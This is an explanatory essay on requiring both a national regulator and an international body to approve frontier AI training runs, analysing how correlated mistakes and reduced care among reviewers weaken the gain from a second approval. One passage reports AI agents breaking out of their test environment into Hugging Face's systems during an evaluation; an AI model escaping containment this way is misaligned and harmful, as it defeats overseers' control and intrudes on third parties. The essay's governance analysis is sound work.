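# When two regulators must both approve a frontier AI training run: shared mistakes and reduced care

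## What would two approvals for an AI training run involve, and which mistake are they meant to prevent?

Dual approval is a rule under which an activity may start only if two separate authorities approve it. Applied to advanced artificial intelligence, it would stop a company from building its most powerful new model until a national regulator and an international body had both agreed. The idea combines a proposal that governments license large AI projects before they begin, much as they license new aircraft and medicines before sale, with a proposal for an international AI agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes. The reason for requiring both approvals is that the international body may notice a danger that the national regulator overlooked.

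### What a regulator could examine before a run starts

An AI model gets its abilities from training, a computation in which thousands of specialised chips adjust the model's internal numbers (its weights) over weeks or months. A frontier training run is one that produces a model at or beyond the level of the most capable existing ones. Regulators need to recognise such a run in advance, usually by the amount of computation it will use, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, put the frontier at about 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly five times what GPT-4 had needed. Only a few companies could then afford such runs, and each did one or two a year.

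Belfield acknowledges that computation is only a proxy for what a model can do. Governments care about the model's abilities, but they often discover them after training has finished, or even after release. A regulator who must decide before the run starts therefore has only indirect evidence, because the model does not exist yet.

Most of that evidence would come from the developer. Belfield expects governments to require notice of planned runs first and then, as risks rise, a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the run is acceptably safe. Nuclear power plant operators already have to write them. For a training run, the safety case would probably contain a forecast of the model's capabilities and risks, the developer's security arrangements, and a plan for testing the model.

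The forecast is the hardest part to check. Developers can extrapolate from smaller runs, because performance has tended to rise predictably with computation and data. But Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier AI, warns that some abilities have appeared suddenly as models grew, and a smooth extrapolation would miss those.

Tests of earlier models give firmer evidence, since an evaluator can run those models. In November 2026, OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to assess its systems from inside. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors get access, as each evaluation requires, to source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model from partway through training. METR's work centres on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training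 by trial and reward. A regulator could ask for the same access, but it would need a legal right to enter, whereas the four assessors are there by agreement with OpenAI.

Security plans matter because a thief who copies the weights has the model for good. RAND, an American research institute, grades protection on a scale from SL1 to SL5. Belfield reported in 2024 that no company had reached SL3, the level at which a developer could probably stop criminal gangs or a disloyal employee. The regulator would also want assurance that no undeclared run is under way elsewhere. One method Belfield describes is to send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an unreported run.

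Most proposals require approval at release, but events in the summer of 2026 give a reason to require it before training. During an evaluation, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI, said three conditions for losing control had come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* (2026) adds that this and similar incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic all took place in testing, before the systems reached customers. Approval at release would have come too late to prevent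 any of them. Approval before training would have helped only if the reviewers had also asked how the developer planned to contain the model during later tests, so the file should include the testing plan as well as the forecast.

### Published schemes, and how two approvals would fit together

*Certified Safe* bases its procedure on the US Federal Aviation Administration's certification of new aircraft types. A developer needs a Training Authorization before training any model whose planned computation exceeds a large threshold. To get one, it submits details of the model, a timeline and estimates of how capabilities will progress, and the regulator verifies that agreed safety and security measures are in place. During training, which is monitored, the regulator lists the requirements for lawful deployment, and the developer plans an experiment to meet each one. After training, the developer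 runs the experiments, and the regulator checks the results before setting the terms on which the developer may deploy the model.

The same proposal describes what could go wrong, such as a company using a model internally without permission. It also notes that nobody yet has a complete list of requirements that would guarantee a model is ready to deploy, or reliable experiments to show that a model meets each one. A second regulator would face the same two problems.

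Belfield also foresees regulators approving individual runs in advance, as they already do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. His international agency would harmonise, monitor and certify the national systems, and states without a certified system could not import the most advanced AI chips. Because the agency would assess the regulators and leave individual runs to them, each run would need only one approval.

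Dual approval would go one step further and give the international body its own vote on every run. In the simplest version, the developer sends one safety case to both authorities, either may demand changes or more tests, and training begins once both have signed. The designers would still have to decide whether the two review at the same time or the international body waits for the national verdict, and whether the international body runs its own tests. If it only reads the national regulator's report, it is unlikely to find anything the regulator missed. Since so much of the evidence appears during training, the designers might also ask both authorities to review the run again at set checkpoints, which would fit naturally into the monitoring stage in *Certified Safe*.

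### The two mistakes

A reviewer can make a false approval, which lets a dangerous run start, or a false refusal, which blocks a run that was acceptably safe.

*Certified Safe* describes a false approval from 1937. The control laboratory of S.E. Massengill, an American drug company, cleared a liquid form of a common antibacterial drug after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance. Nobody had tested it for toxicity. It contained diethylene glycol, a poison, and more than 100 people died.

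False refusals are harder to detect than false approvals, since nobody learns how a blocked run would have turned out. They forfeit benefits, waste preparation, and may let a developer in a country without the rule get ahead. But a developer can usually revise a refused application and try again, whereas nobody can recall a model that has escaped or been stolen. This difference is the main argument for accepting more false refusals in return for fewer false approvals.

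Requiring both signatures makes exactly that trade, because either authority can block:

| National regulator | International body | If the run is dangerous | If the run is acceptably safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| approves | approves | false approval | run starts, correctly |
| approves | refuses | danger stopped | false refusal |
| refuses | approves | danger stopped | false refusal |
| refuses | refuses | danger stopped | false refusal |

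For a dangerous run to start, both authorities must fail to notice the danger. Only one of them needs to see it.

Some invented numbers show why this looks so attractive. Call the probability that a reviewer approves a dangerous run its miss rate, and suppose that each authority has a miss rate of 10%. Out of 1,000 dangerous applications the national regulator approves 100. The international body examines those 100 and, missing one in ten, approves 10. The joint miss rate, the probability that both approve a dangerous run, is

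0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, or 1%.

If the two reviewers err independently, requiring both approvals cuts false approvals from 10% of dangerous runs to 1%, even though the second reviewer is no better than the first. If either authority's approval were enough, a developer could take its application to whichever one would approve it, and the same two reviewers would let through 1 − (0.90 × 0.90) = 19% of dangerous runs. Requiring both approvals also blocks more safe runs. If each authority wrongly refuses 10% of safe runs, again independently, 19% of them fail to get both approvals.

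The effect of a 1% miss rate depends on how many dangerous runs there are. Belfield thought that international governance could focus on five to ten companies; at one or two runs each, that makes at most 20 a year. Suppose there are 20 and one in ten is dangerous. A single reviewer with a 10% miss rate would then let through a dangerous run about once in five years, and two independent reviewers about once in fifty. A few years of experience couldn't show which miss rate applied, because the record would most likely be clean in both cases.

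The calculation depends on two unstated assumptions. It assumes that both authorities agree on what counts as "dangerous", but they might interpret the evidence the same way and still disagree about how much risk is acceptable. It also assumes independence, meaning that the international body is as good at catching dangers the national regulator missed as it is at catching dangers in general. The second number in the multiplication should be the conditional miss rate, the probability that the international body misses a danger given that the national regulator missed it, and this is not necessarily 10%.

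### Where things stand in December 2026

No binding dual approval for AI training runs appears to exist anywhere, and the United States has disclaimed even a single mandatory approval. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. Under the order, the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models" based on their ability to carry out cyberattacks and similar tasks. Developers may then volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing models.

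The testing framework under the order is hard to judge from outside because the White House finalised it in August without publishing it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). It was still secret in mid-October, and *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) listed among the unknowns whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments, which matters to Britain and to any future international reviewer.

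Some observers doubt that "voluntary" is the right word. In June the government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, over worries that users could bypass the models' safeguards. The company could not check nationalities in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone, as Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) describes in detail. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, sees the episode as the start of de facto licensing. That may be right, but the order applied to finished models already on sale to the public and gave no one a say over whether a company may start training.

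The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives of six technology companies signed on 29 September, has less legal force. The companies promise internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a committee of the board. The National Law Review notes that the accord carries no penalties, names no supervising agency and leaves open who qualifies as an independent auditor. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the companies agreed at a meeting on 3 December to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027.

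Some bills in Congress go further. The closest to a permit to train is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026), companies would need authorisation from a new federal department to develop advanced models, and the bill also calls for international agreements against superintelligence. It provides for a single national licence and was still in committee when Tom's Guide described it. Of three other bills, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, judge the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials limit how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to come into effect. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI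 Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain, with different parties controlling Congress and the White House from January.

The European Union has the strongest powers of this kind. Its AI Act places binding duties on companies that offer general-purpose models, and heavier ones on those whose models pose systemic risk. The European Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model and require a company to restrict or withdraw it. But a company does not need the Commission's permission to begin a training run.

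At the international level, there are only calls to create an institution. On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a statement, with 22 signatories, that asks UN member states to explore an institution able to set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when AI systems cross defined capability thresholds. The statement creates no agency and binds no one, and Hindustan Times (2026) reported that the United States, China, Britain and France had not signed it. Support has since passed 30 countries, according to Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies*. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, then proposed a UN framework convention. He thinks it is too late to ask for a pause and that institutions that set safeguards are the better hope, as Garekar (2026) reported in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*. Biometric Update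 observes that it remains open whether such a body would have its own enforcement powers or leave enforcement to national governments. None of these governments has asked for anything as strong as a vote on individual training runs.

The case for dual approval therefore has no working example in AI and depends heavily on the step from 10% to 1%. There are two reasons to doubt that step. The authorities may make the same mistakes, since both would read the same safety case from the developer and probably rely on similar tests. Each may also take less care because it expects the other to catch what it misses, in which case the 10% figure for a reviewer working alone would no longer apply to either.

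## How much does a second reviewer help when both tend to make the same mistakes?

The step from 10% to 1% holds only if the international body's conditional miss rate is also 10%. In general,

joint miss rate = national regulator's miss rate × international body's conditional miss rate

This equation needs no assumption about independence, because it counts the dangerous runs that get past both regulators. Suppose each regulator misses 100 of 1,000 dangerous runs, but the international body misses 55 of the 100 that the national regulator missed. If their mistakes were independent, it would be expected to miss 10 of those. The international body's overall miss rate is still 10%, but more than half of its misses are now runs that the national regulator also missed, which are the ones where a second opinion matters.

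### Putting a number on the overlap

Statisticians usually describe this overlap with a correlation coefficient, ρ (the Greek letter rho). Here it measures how far the two authorities' misses fall on the same runs. It is 0 if they miss independently and 1 if they miss exactly the same runs. With eA and eB for the two miss rates,

joint miss rate = eA × eB + ρ × √(eA(1 − eA) × eB(1 − eB))

The product eA × eB is the chance that both reviewers err if their mistakes are independent, and the rest of the formula is the increase due to shared mistakes. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, derive the same relation for two computer programs that guard against the same accident, and the algebra is the same for human reviewers.

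With both miss rates at 10% and ρ = 0.5, the joint rate is

0.10 × 0.10 + 0.5 × √(0.09 × 0.09) = 0.01 + 0.045 = 0.055, or 5.5%.

The table below gives the results for other values of ρ. Its last column uses the earlier scenario in which developers propose two dangerous runs a year.

| ρ | Conditional miss rate | Joint miss rate | Both approve a dangerous run about once in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% | 50 years |
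| 0.25 | 32.5% | 3.25% | 15 years |
| 0.5 | 55% | 5.5% | 9 years |
| 0.75 | 77.5% | 7.75% | 6 to 7 years |
| 1 | 100% | 10% | 5 years |

A correlation of 0.11 between the two regulators' mistakes, which many researchers would call weak, doubles the rate at which both miss a problem, from 1% to 2%. At a correlation of 0.5, the second approval still prevents 45% of the false approvals that a single regulator would make. That may well be worth having, but it is half the 90% that the scheme's designers expected.

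### Why shared mistakes cannot make two approvals worse than one

A dangerous run gets through only if both the national regulator and the international body miss it, so the joint miss rate cannot exceed either authority's own miss rate. If one authority misses 10% of dangerous runs and the other misses 4%, at most 4% get through. In the worst case, the weaker authority catches nothing that the stronger one misses, so requiring its approval adds nothing to safety.

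This ceiling also makes ρ easy to misread. When two reviewers have different miss rates, they cannot miss exactly the same runs, so ρ cannot reach 1. With miss rates of 10% and 4%, it stops at about 0.61. At that value the weaker reviewer misses every danger that the stronger one misses, but a reader might think the two still brought a fair amount of independent judgment. The weaker reviewer's miss rate on the dangers the stronger one misses is harder to misinterpret, since it would be 100%.

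Redundancy can make an engineered system worse, but the examples usually involve a majority vote. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) considers inputs on which 60% of all programmers would write a program that fails. A single program fails on such an input 60% of the time, a majority of three fails about 65% of the time, and adding more programs raises the failure rate further. Under dual approval, two reviewers who each have an independent 60% chance of missing a problem would both miss it 36% of the time, because one dissenting reviewer is enough to stop the run.

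When errors are correlated, the second approval also blocks fewer additional safe runs. If each authority wrongly refuses 10% of safe runs, the two together block 19% when they err independently, 14.5% when ρ = 0.5, and 10% when they always refuse the same ones. If they agree about every run, safe or dangerous, the second approval has no effect on safety either.

This analysis assumes that each authority's own miss rate is fixed. If either takes less care because the other is also reviewing, its miss rate rises, and so does the ceiling.

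### One fault that defeats both

Engineers faced this problem long before AI regulation, because they need to know how much backups improve reliability. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, describes the usual calculation in aviation. If one component has a 0.0001 chance of failing in a given period, two independent ones have a 0.00000001 chance of both failing. Engineers can claim this ten-thousandfold improvement without testing for it, which is a large part of the calculation's appeal when the US aviation regulator allows no more than one failure in a billion hours.

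Redundant components can fail together when they have something in common. In June 1996, less than 40 seconds into the first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5, its guidance computer and an identical backup both shut down within a fraction of a second because each had produced a number too large for it to handle. The rocket broke up. In 1982 a British Airways Boeing 747 flew through volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean, and all four engines stopped. They restarted once the aircraft had dropped out of the cloud. Airlines had thought a quadruple engine failure so unlikely that they trained pilots to treat any sign of one as a faulty instrument.

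A common-cause failure is one fault that defeats several safeguards at once, and the simplest way to allow for it is the beta-factor model. It divides each safeguard's failures into those that affect it alone and those whose cause strikes every safeguard together. The common-cause share is β. If both reviewers have miss rate p, then approximately

joint miss rate = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The term βp covers the shared faults, which get past both reviewers. The squared term covers dangers that both miss for separate reasons. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) cites an earlier engineering study that put β between 0.07 and 0.4 for hardware. Nobody has estimated β for regulators, but if each reviewer missed 10% of dangers, those two values would give joint miss rates of about 1.6% and 4.4%.

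In this model, hiring better reviewers reduces joint misses much less when the reviewers share faults. Suppose both authorities improve until each misses only 1% of dangerous runs. If their mistakes were independent, the rate at which both miss a dangerous run would fall a hundredfold, from 1% to 0.01%. With β at 0.4, it falls only about elevenfold, from 4.4% to 0.4%, because shared faults now account for nearly all of the runs that both miss.

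Even that assumes β stays the same as reviewers improve, which Littlewood doubts. Common faults may differ in kind from individual ones. If so, extra effort would remove mostly individual faults, and β would rise. For example, more careful staff at each authority would catch their own slips, but not a flaw in a test that both authorities use. Littlewood also gives the opposite argument, that methods that improve overall reliability are just as good at finding common faults, and concludes that there is little hard evidence either way.

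### Cases that are hard for everyone

Removing whatever the two reviewers share, as the beta-factor model might suggest, would not in general make their mistakes independent, even if they used different tests and different staff and never spoke to each other. Eckhardt and Lee proved this for computer programs, and Littlewood and colleagues point out that the same mathematics describes people who make common mistakes on the same task.

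The difficulty of a dangerous training run, θ (theta), is the probability that a randomly chosen qualified reviewer would approve it. θ might be 0.01 for an obvious danger and 0.8 for a subtle one. The two reviewers work separately, so their errors on any particular run are independent, and the chance that both approve it is θ × θ.

But nobody knows in advance which run will arrive, so the joint miss rate is the average of θ² over all dangerous runs. The average of a squared quantity equals the square of its average plus its variance, which measures how widely it spreads around that average. If p is the average of θ, which is also the miss rate of a single reviewer, then

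joint miss rate = p² + Var(θ)

Because variance is never negative, the joint rate is at least p². It equals p² only if every dangerous run is equally hard to recognise, which is implausible.

Suppose that 90% of dangerous runs are fairly easy to recognise, and a reviewer misses each of them with probability 0.02. The other 10% are hard, and a reviewer misses each with probability 0.82. A single reviewer's miss rate is

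0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.82 = 0.10, or 10%,

the same as before. For two reviewers it is

0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82² = 0.0676, or about 6.8%.

When the national regulator misses a dangerous run, that is evidence that the run is hard. Only 10% of dangerous runs are hard, but 82% of the ones it misses are. The international body's help matters only for these missed runs, so the cases it needs to catch are mostly hard, and it misses 68% of them, even though it has no contact with the national regulator and shares none of its staff or tools.

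Adding reviewers from the same pool would lower the joint error rate only slowly. Requiring a third approval brings it down to 5.5%, and getting below the 1% expected from two independent reviewers would take twelve approvals.

How much this matters depends on how much difficulty varies from case to case. Eckhardt and Lee give a mild example with two similar coins, each of which lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the conditions are equally likely, both coins land tails 26% of the time, against 25% for independent tosses, which is a negligible difference. In a small example by Littlewood and colleagues, almost every input is very easy and failures are concentrated on a few. A single program fails on 0.58% of inputs, and two programs fail together on 0.37%. Multiplying the single-program rate by itself gives 0.0034%, which is too low by a factor of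 about a hundred.

Dangerous training runs seem closer to this second situation. A developer that openly planned to leave its model's weights unprotected would alarm any competent reviewer, but nearly all reviewers could miss a dangerous ability that appears suddenly at a scale nobody has tried before.

### Reviewers who find different things hard

Eckhardt and Lee assume that both reviewers come from the same pool and so find the same runs hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that assumption. They let the two sides work by different methods, each with its own pattern of difficulty, θA and θB. The joint rate then becomes

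joint miss rate = pA × pB + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if runs that are hard for one reviewer tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. Since it can be negative, two reviewers can in principle make the same mistake less often than they would if their mistakes were independent.

Keep the same numbers, so that each authority finds 10% of dangerous runs hard, but suppose that these are different runs. Perhaps the national regulator is good at judging cyberattack capabilities and poor at judging biological ones, while the international body is the reverse. Now 80% of dangerous runs are easy for both, 10% are hard only for the national regulator, and 10% are hard only for the international body. The joint rate is

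0.8 × 0.02 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.82 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.82 = 0.0036, or about 0.4%.

Each authority still misses 10% of dangerous runs when it works alone. Partial overlap gives results in between:

| Share of one authority's hard runs that are also hard for the other | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|
| none | 0.4% |
| 10% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 3.6% |
| all | 6.8% |

If each authority finds a tenth of the runs hard, independence corresponds to an overlap of 10%, the amount expected by chance. The two would do better than independent reviewers only if they covered each other's weak spots better than chance. Littlewood and colleagues think this may be only a mathematical curiosity, and they see no way to justify assuming it in a real application. They cite one experiment that found a negative correlation, but they call it rather contrived.

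Two reviewers who use different methods should do better than two who use the same method, even if they find many of the same cases hard, provided the methods are equally good on average. If the second method is much weaker overall, it may miss so much that a second reviewer using the first method would be better, even though both reviewers would tend to miss the same problems.

### An experiment with 27 programs

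These models predict that people who work separately will often fail together. In the 1980s two computer scientists tested this on a scale that nobody has matched with regulators. They studied N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and the system compares their answers. Its advocates expected the programs to fail independently. Interest in the technique later faded, largely because of cost, but Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that people have started experimenting with it again now that language models write code cheaply.

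Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, to write the same program. It had to read simulated radar data, check 15 conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. An earlier experiment had helped debug the specification, and the students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 acceptance tests, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from every program. The experimenters then ran all 27 programs on one million random test cases and compared every output with that of a heavily tested reference program.

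All 27 programs succeeded on at least 99.03% of the tests, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9%, and six never failed. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates imply that two or more would have failed on the same test about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two of the tests eight programs failed together. The statistic measuring the gap between expected and actual shared failures was 100.51, and any value above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence.

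Knight and Leveson's counts also show that a second program still helped a great deal. On average, two of the 27 programs chosen at random failed together on about 13 tests in a million, while a single program failed on about 700. The pair therefore failed roughly 54 times less often than one program, but roughly 36 times more often than multiplying the two programs' failure rates would predict. Part of the improvement was luck that may not carry over to regulators. One bad program accounted for just over half of all the failures, and at least 87% of its failures were on tests that every other program passed.

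The averages hide large differences between pairs. Program 8 failed 323 tests and program 20 failed 936. If their failures had been independent, they would have coincided on about 0.3 of a test, so probably never. In fact, program 20 failed every test that program 8 failed, which is the most overlap possible, so anyone who already had program 8 would have gained nothing by adding program 20. Programs 6 and 22 failed together 15 times, where 11 would be expected if their failures were independent. Both pairs had one program from each university, and nobody could have told from the way the students worked which pair would be worth having.

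Some of the faults arose because separate programmers overlooked the same thing. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in mathematics but fails in borderline cases on a computer with limited precision. More than one programmer checked whether three points lie on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero, forgetting that the angle could also be 180 degrees. That mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the second failed only when the first did. Neither fault came from the specification.

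### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped to found N-version programming, and several of his former students attacked the result for years. Knight and Leveson answered their objections one by one in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, nearly five years after first presenting their results.

The critics argued that the programs were written in a casual classroom process and tested too little. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that had published failure rates. They added that the 200 acceptance tests were meant only to ensure that each program was fit for the experiment. They also cited a later study of eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that produced shared failures. Test writers may well overlook the same cases as programmers.

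The critics also claimed that their own work had given a different result. In a UCLA experiment with six programs, the team removed 82 faults before accepting the programs, and only one pair of those faults was identical. Knight and Leveson's answer seems decisive. Independence depends on whether programs fail on the same inputs, and the UCLA team counted faults without reporting that. Two programs can fail on the same input because of different faults, and in the Knight and Leveson experiment many did. Conversely, four programs contained the cosine mistake, but it made more than one of them fail on the same test only eight times. Two regulators could likewise approve the same dangerous run for different reasons, and their written reasoning would have nothing in common.

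One objection has some force for software but almost none for regulators. Mark Joseph, one of the former students, argued that a system that compares its programs' answers fails only if the programs give similar wrong answers, because different answers would reveal the error. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that cannot produce an answer has also failed. A regulator, however, can only approve or refuse, so if both authorities miss the danger, they give the same wrong answer and no disagreement reveals the mistake.

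The best evidence in the dispute is a replication organised by NASA, in which programmers at four universities wrote 20 programs and researchers ran them on 921,000 test cases. Knight and Leveson report that the researchers also found dependent failures, and that the average failure rate fell from 0.6% for single programs to 0.02% for groups of three. Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues published the study in 1991 as *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. Knight and John Kelly, one of the critics, were both co-authors.

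Neither experiment used professional programmers or large programs, and Knight and Leveson said that their result might not extend to other problems. They suspected that professionals would do no better, because students' errors are probably more random. One of their participants had more than ten years of professional experience, and that person's program still shared failures with the program of a student who had none. The experiments are evidence about regulators only by analogy. But they show that working separately without communicating is not enough to make people's errors independent, even on a small, well-specified problem. Forecasting what an untrained model will be able to do is a larger and less well-specified problem.

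### Finding out how much two reviewers overlap

Knight and Leveson could measure the overlap because they had a million test cases and knew the right answer to each. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that it takes about 4,600 consecutive failure-free demands to show with 99% confidence that a system fails no more than once in 1,000 demands. At the same confidence, it would take about 460 dangerous applications with no joint miss to show that two regulators' joint miss rate is below 1%. At two dangerous applications a year, that would take 230 years, and somebody would still have to establish which applications had been dangerous.

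Assuming independence does not solve this problem. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that when the required failure rates are extremely low, no feasible experiment can justify the assumption, and the subjective arguments for it are too weak to replace one. The difficulty model does not supply the missing number either, because estimating θ for a single run would take many separate reviews of that run. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes the model as essentially conceptual for this reason.

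What regulators could do is sort dangers into classes and multiply within each class. Suppose that half of all dangerous runs involve familiar dangers, which each authority misses 2% of the time, and half involve new ones, which each misses 18% of the time. The overall miss rate is again 10%, but the calculation by class gives

0.5 × 0.02² + 0.5 × 0.18² = 0.0164, or about 1.6%.

Littlewood and colleagues suggest treating such a figure as the most anyone may claim for a pair of safeguards. The true rate at which both regulators miss a danger is probably higher, because some runs within each class will be harder to judge than others. The regulators would also need a separate miss rate for each class, which they could get only by reviewing applications whose dangers someone else already knew.

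## Why might each reviewer be less careful when another must also approve?

Two approvals are guaranteed to be no worse than one only if both reviewers work as carefully as they would alone. Engineers can often assume this about backups, because a spare pump runs the same way whether or not another pump is installed. But regulators know about each other, and that may make each less careful. If the national regulator catches 90% of dangerous runs on its own but only 70% when an international body is also checking, the second approval has to make up for that drop before it adds any safety.

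### Duty, effort and blame

Reviewers might relax because they feel less responsible, because extra work achieves less, or because they expect to share the blame for a mistake.

Psychologists call this weaker sense of duty diffusion of responsibility. According to EBSCO's *Diffusion of responsibility*, much of the research followed the 1964 murder of Kitty Genovese, when witnesses reportedly failed to act. In 1968 the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané staged an emergency to test whether the number of witnesses mattered. Each participant sat alone in a room and talked to other students over an intercom until one of them seemed to have a seizure. Of the participants who believed nobody else could hear it, 85% went for help before the seizure ended. The share fell to 62% among those who believed one other person was listening, and to 31% among those who believed four others were.

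The victim's chance of getting help hardly changed with the number of bystanders. If two bystanders each have a 62% chance of acting, independently of each other, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.38² = 86%. For five bystanders at 31% each, it is 84%. The groups were small, so the close match is partly luck. But adding a second regulator could similarly make each one less careful, leaving the chance that at least one catches a problem about the same.

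Regulators differ from those students in ways that should weaken the effect. Nobody had given the students the job of helping, and they had a few minutes at most to decide, whereas a regulator's staff are paid to look for dangers, have weeks or months to do it, and sign their conclusions. Peter Fischer and colleagues pooled the bystander experiments in 2011 and found that the effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies.

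Even professionals may take less care when others are checking the same work. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, gives the example of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because someone had installed its switches upside down. More than 100 people had taken part in reviews of the spacecraft, and Norman suspects that they missed the fault partly because there were so many of them. He has no direct evidence, though, and the reviewers might instead have shared a blind spot.

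Reviewing a long safety case probably resembles the tasks used in research on social loafing, the tendency to work less hard in a group than alone. Shepperd (1993), in *Productivity Loss in Performance Groups*, attributes the lost effort to people seeing no value in contributing, thinking their contribution will not affect the result, or finding it too burdensome. The second reason seems the most likely in dual approval, since a reviewer can easily believe that the other authority would catch the problem anyway. How much this matters depends on what each reviewer believes about the other. Conte and Jacobs (1997), in *Redundant systems influences on performance*, start from the idea that people's motivation in a redundant system depends on how reliable they think the rest of it is. In the *Redundant Automation Monitoring* experiment, loafing could cancel the gain from a second monitor, but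 people who expected feedback on their own performance worked as carefully as those who were alone.

Free-riding, by contrast, can happen without anyone neglecting their duty. Suppose the national regulator could spend another month examining a safety case. If it is the only reviewer, the extra month prevents a false approval whenever it uncovers a danger. If an international body would catch 90% of those dangers anyway, the month makes a difference only for the remaining 10%. The review would take the same staff time for a tenth of the benefit, so a conscientious manager might reasonably move the staff to other work. Varian explains in *System Reliability and Free Riding* that reliability is a public good when it depends on many people's efforts, and that people tend to provide too little of it if provision is voluntary.

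A reviewer has less to lose from a failure when another reviewer shares the blame. After an accident under dual approval, each authority could point out that the other had approved the run too. In *Responsibility Diffusion in Cooperative Collectives*, Forsyth, Zyzniewski and Giammanco asked members of groups to divide the responsibility for a result. Pairs assigned more responsibility to the other person after a failure than after a success, whereas groups of four tended to accept the blame. Two regulators are a pair, but agencies with lawyers and press offices may behave differently from laboratory volunteers.

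The cause matters because each one predicts different behaviour. A regulator that is free-riding would work harder if it learned that the other authority was short of staff. One that relies on shared blame would have no reason to, because the other authority's approval protects it, however little work went into that approval. A weaker sense of duty might make officials less careful even while they believe they are working as hard as ever.

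### Sagan's warning about nuclear guards

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that extra guards could make the sites less secure. The paper, now the standard reference on how redundancy goes wrong in organisations, describes three mechanisms: common-mode error, social shirking and overcompensation. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints the main passages.

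A common-mode error is the same thing as a common-cause failure. Sagan points out that an added component can itself introduce one. For example, adding an engine to an airliner makes a total loss of power less likely, but the new engine could also explode or catch fire and destroy the rest. Downer illustrates the trade-off with deliberately extreme numbers. Each engine has a one in ten chance of failing during a flight, one in ten of those failures destroys the aircraft, and otherwise the aircraft can fly on a single engine. The chance of losing the aircraft is then 10% with one engine, 2.8% with two and 3.9% with four. Boeing made a similar calculation with realistic figures when it chose two engines for its 777.

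Shared mistakes leave a second reviewer with little to add, but here the second reviewer also creates a new danger. If an international body had access to a developer's checkpoints and source code, as outside assessors now do at OpenAI, it would be one more place from which someone could steal a model's weights. The miss rates do not include that risk. A body that examined the model only on the developer's premises would add less risk.

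Sagan uses the term "social shirking" for people reducing their effort because they believe others will make up for it. He thinks engineers overlook it because redundancy theory comes from the study of machines, whose parts are unaware of each other, while guards at a nuclear site know how many colleagues they have.

Overcompensation means taking more risk because one feels protected. Sagan cites research on American laws that required child-resistant caps on aspirin bottles. Child poisonings increased because parents began leaving the bottles outside the medicine cabinet.

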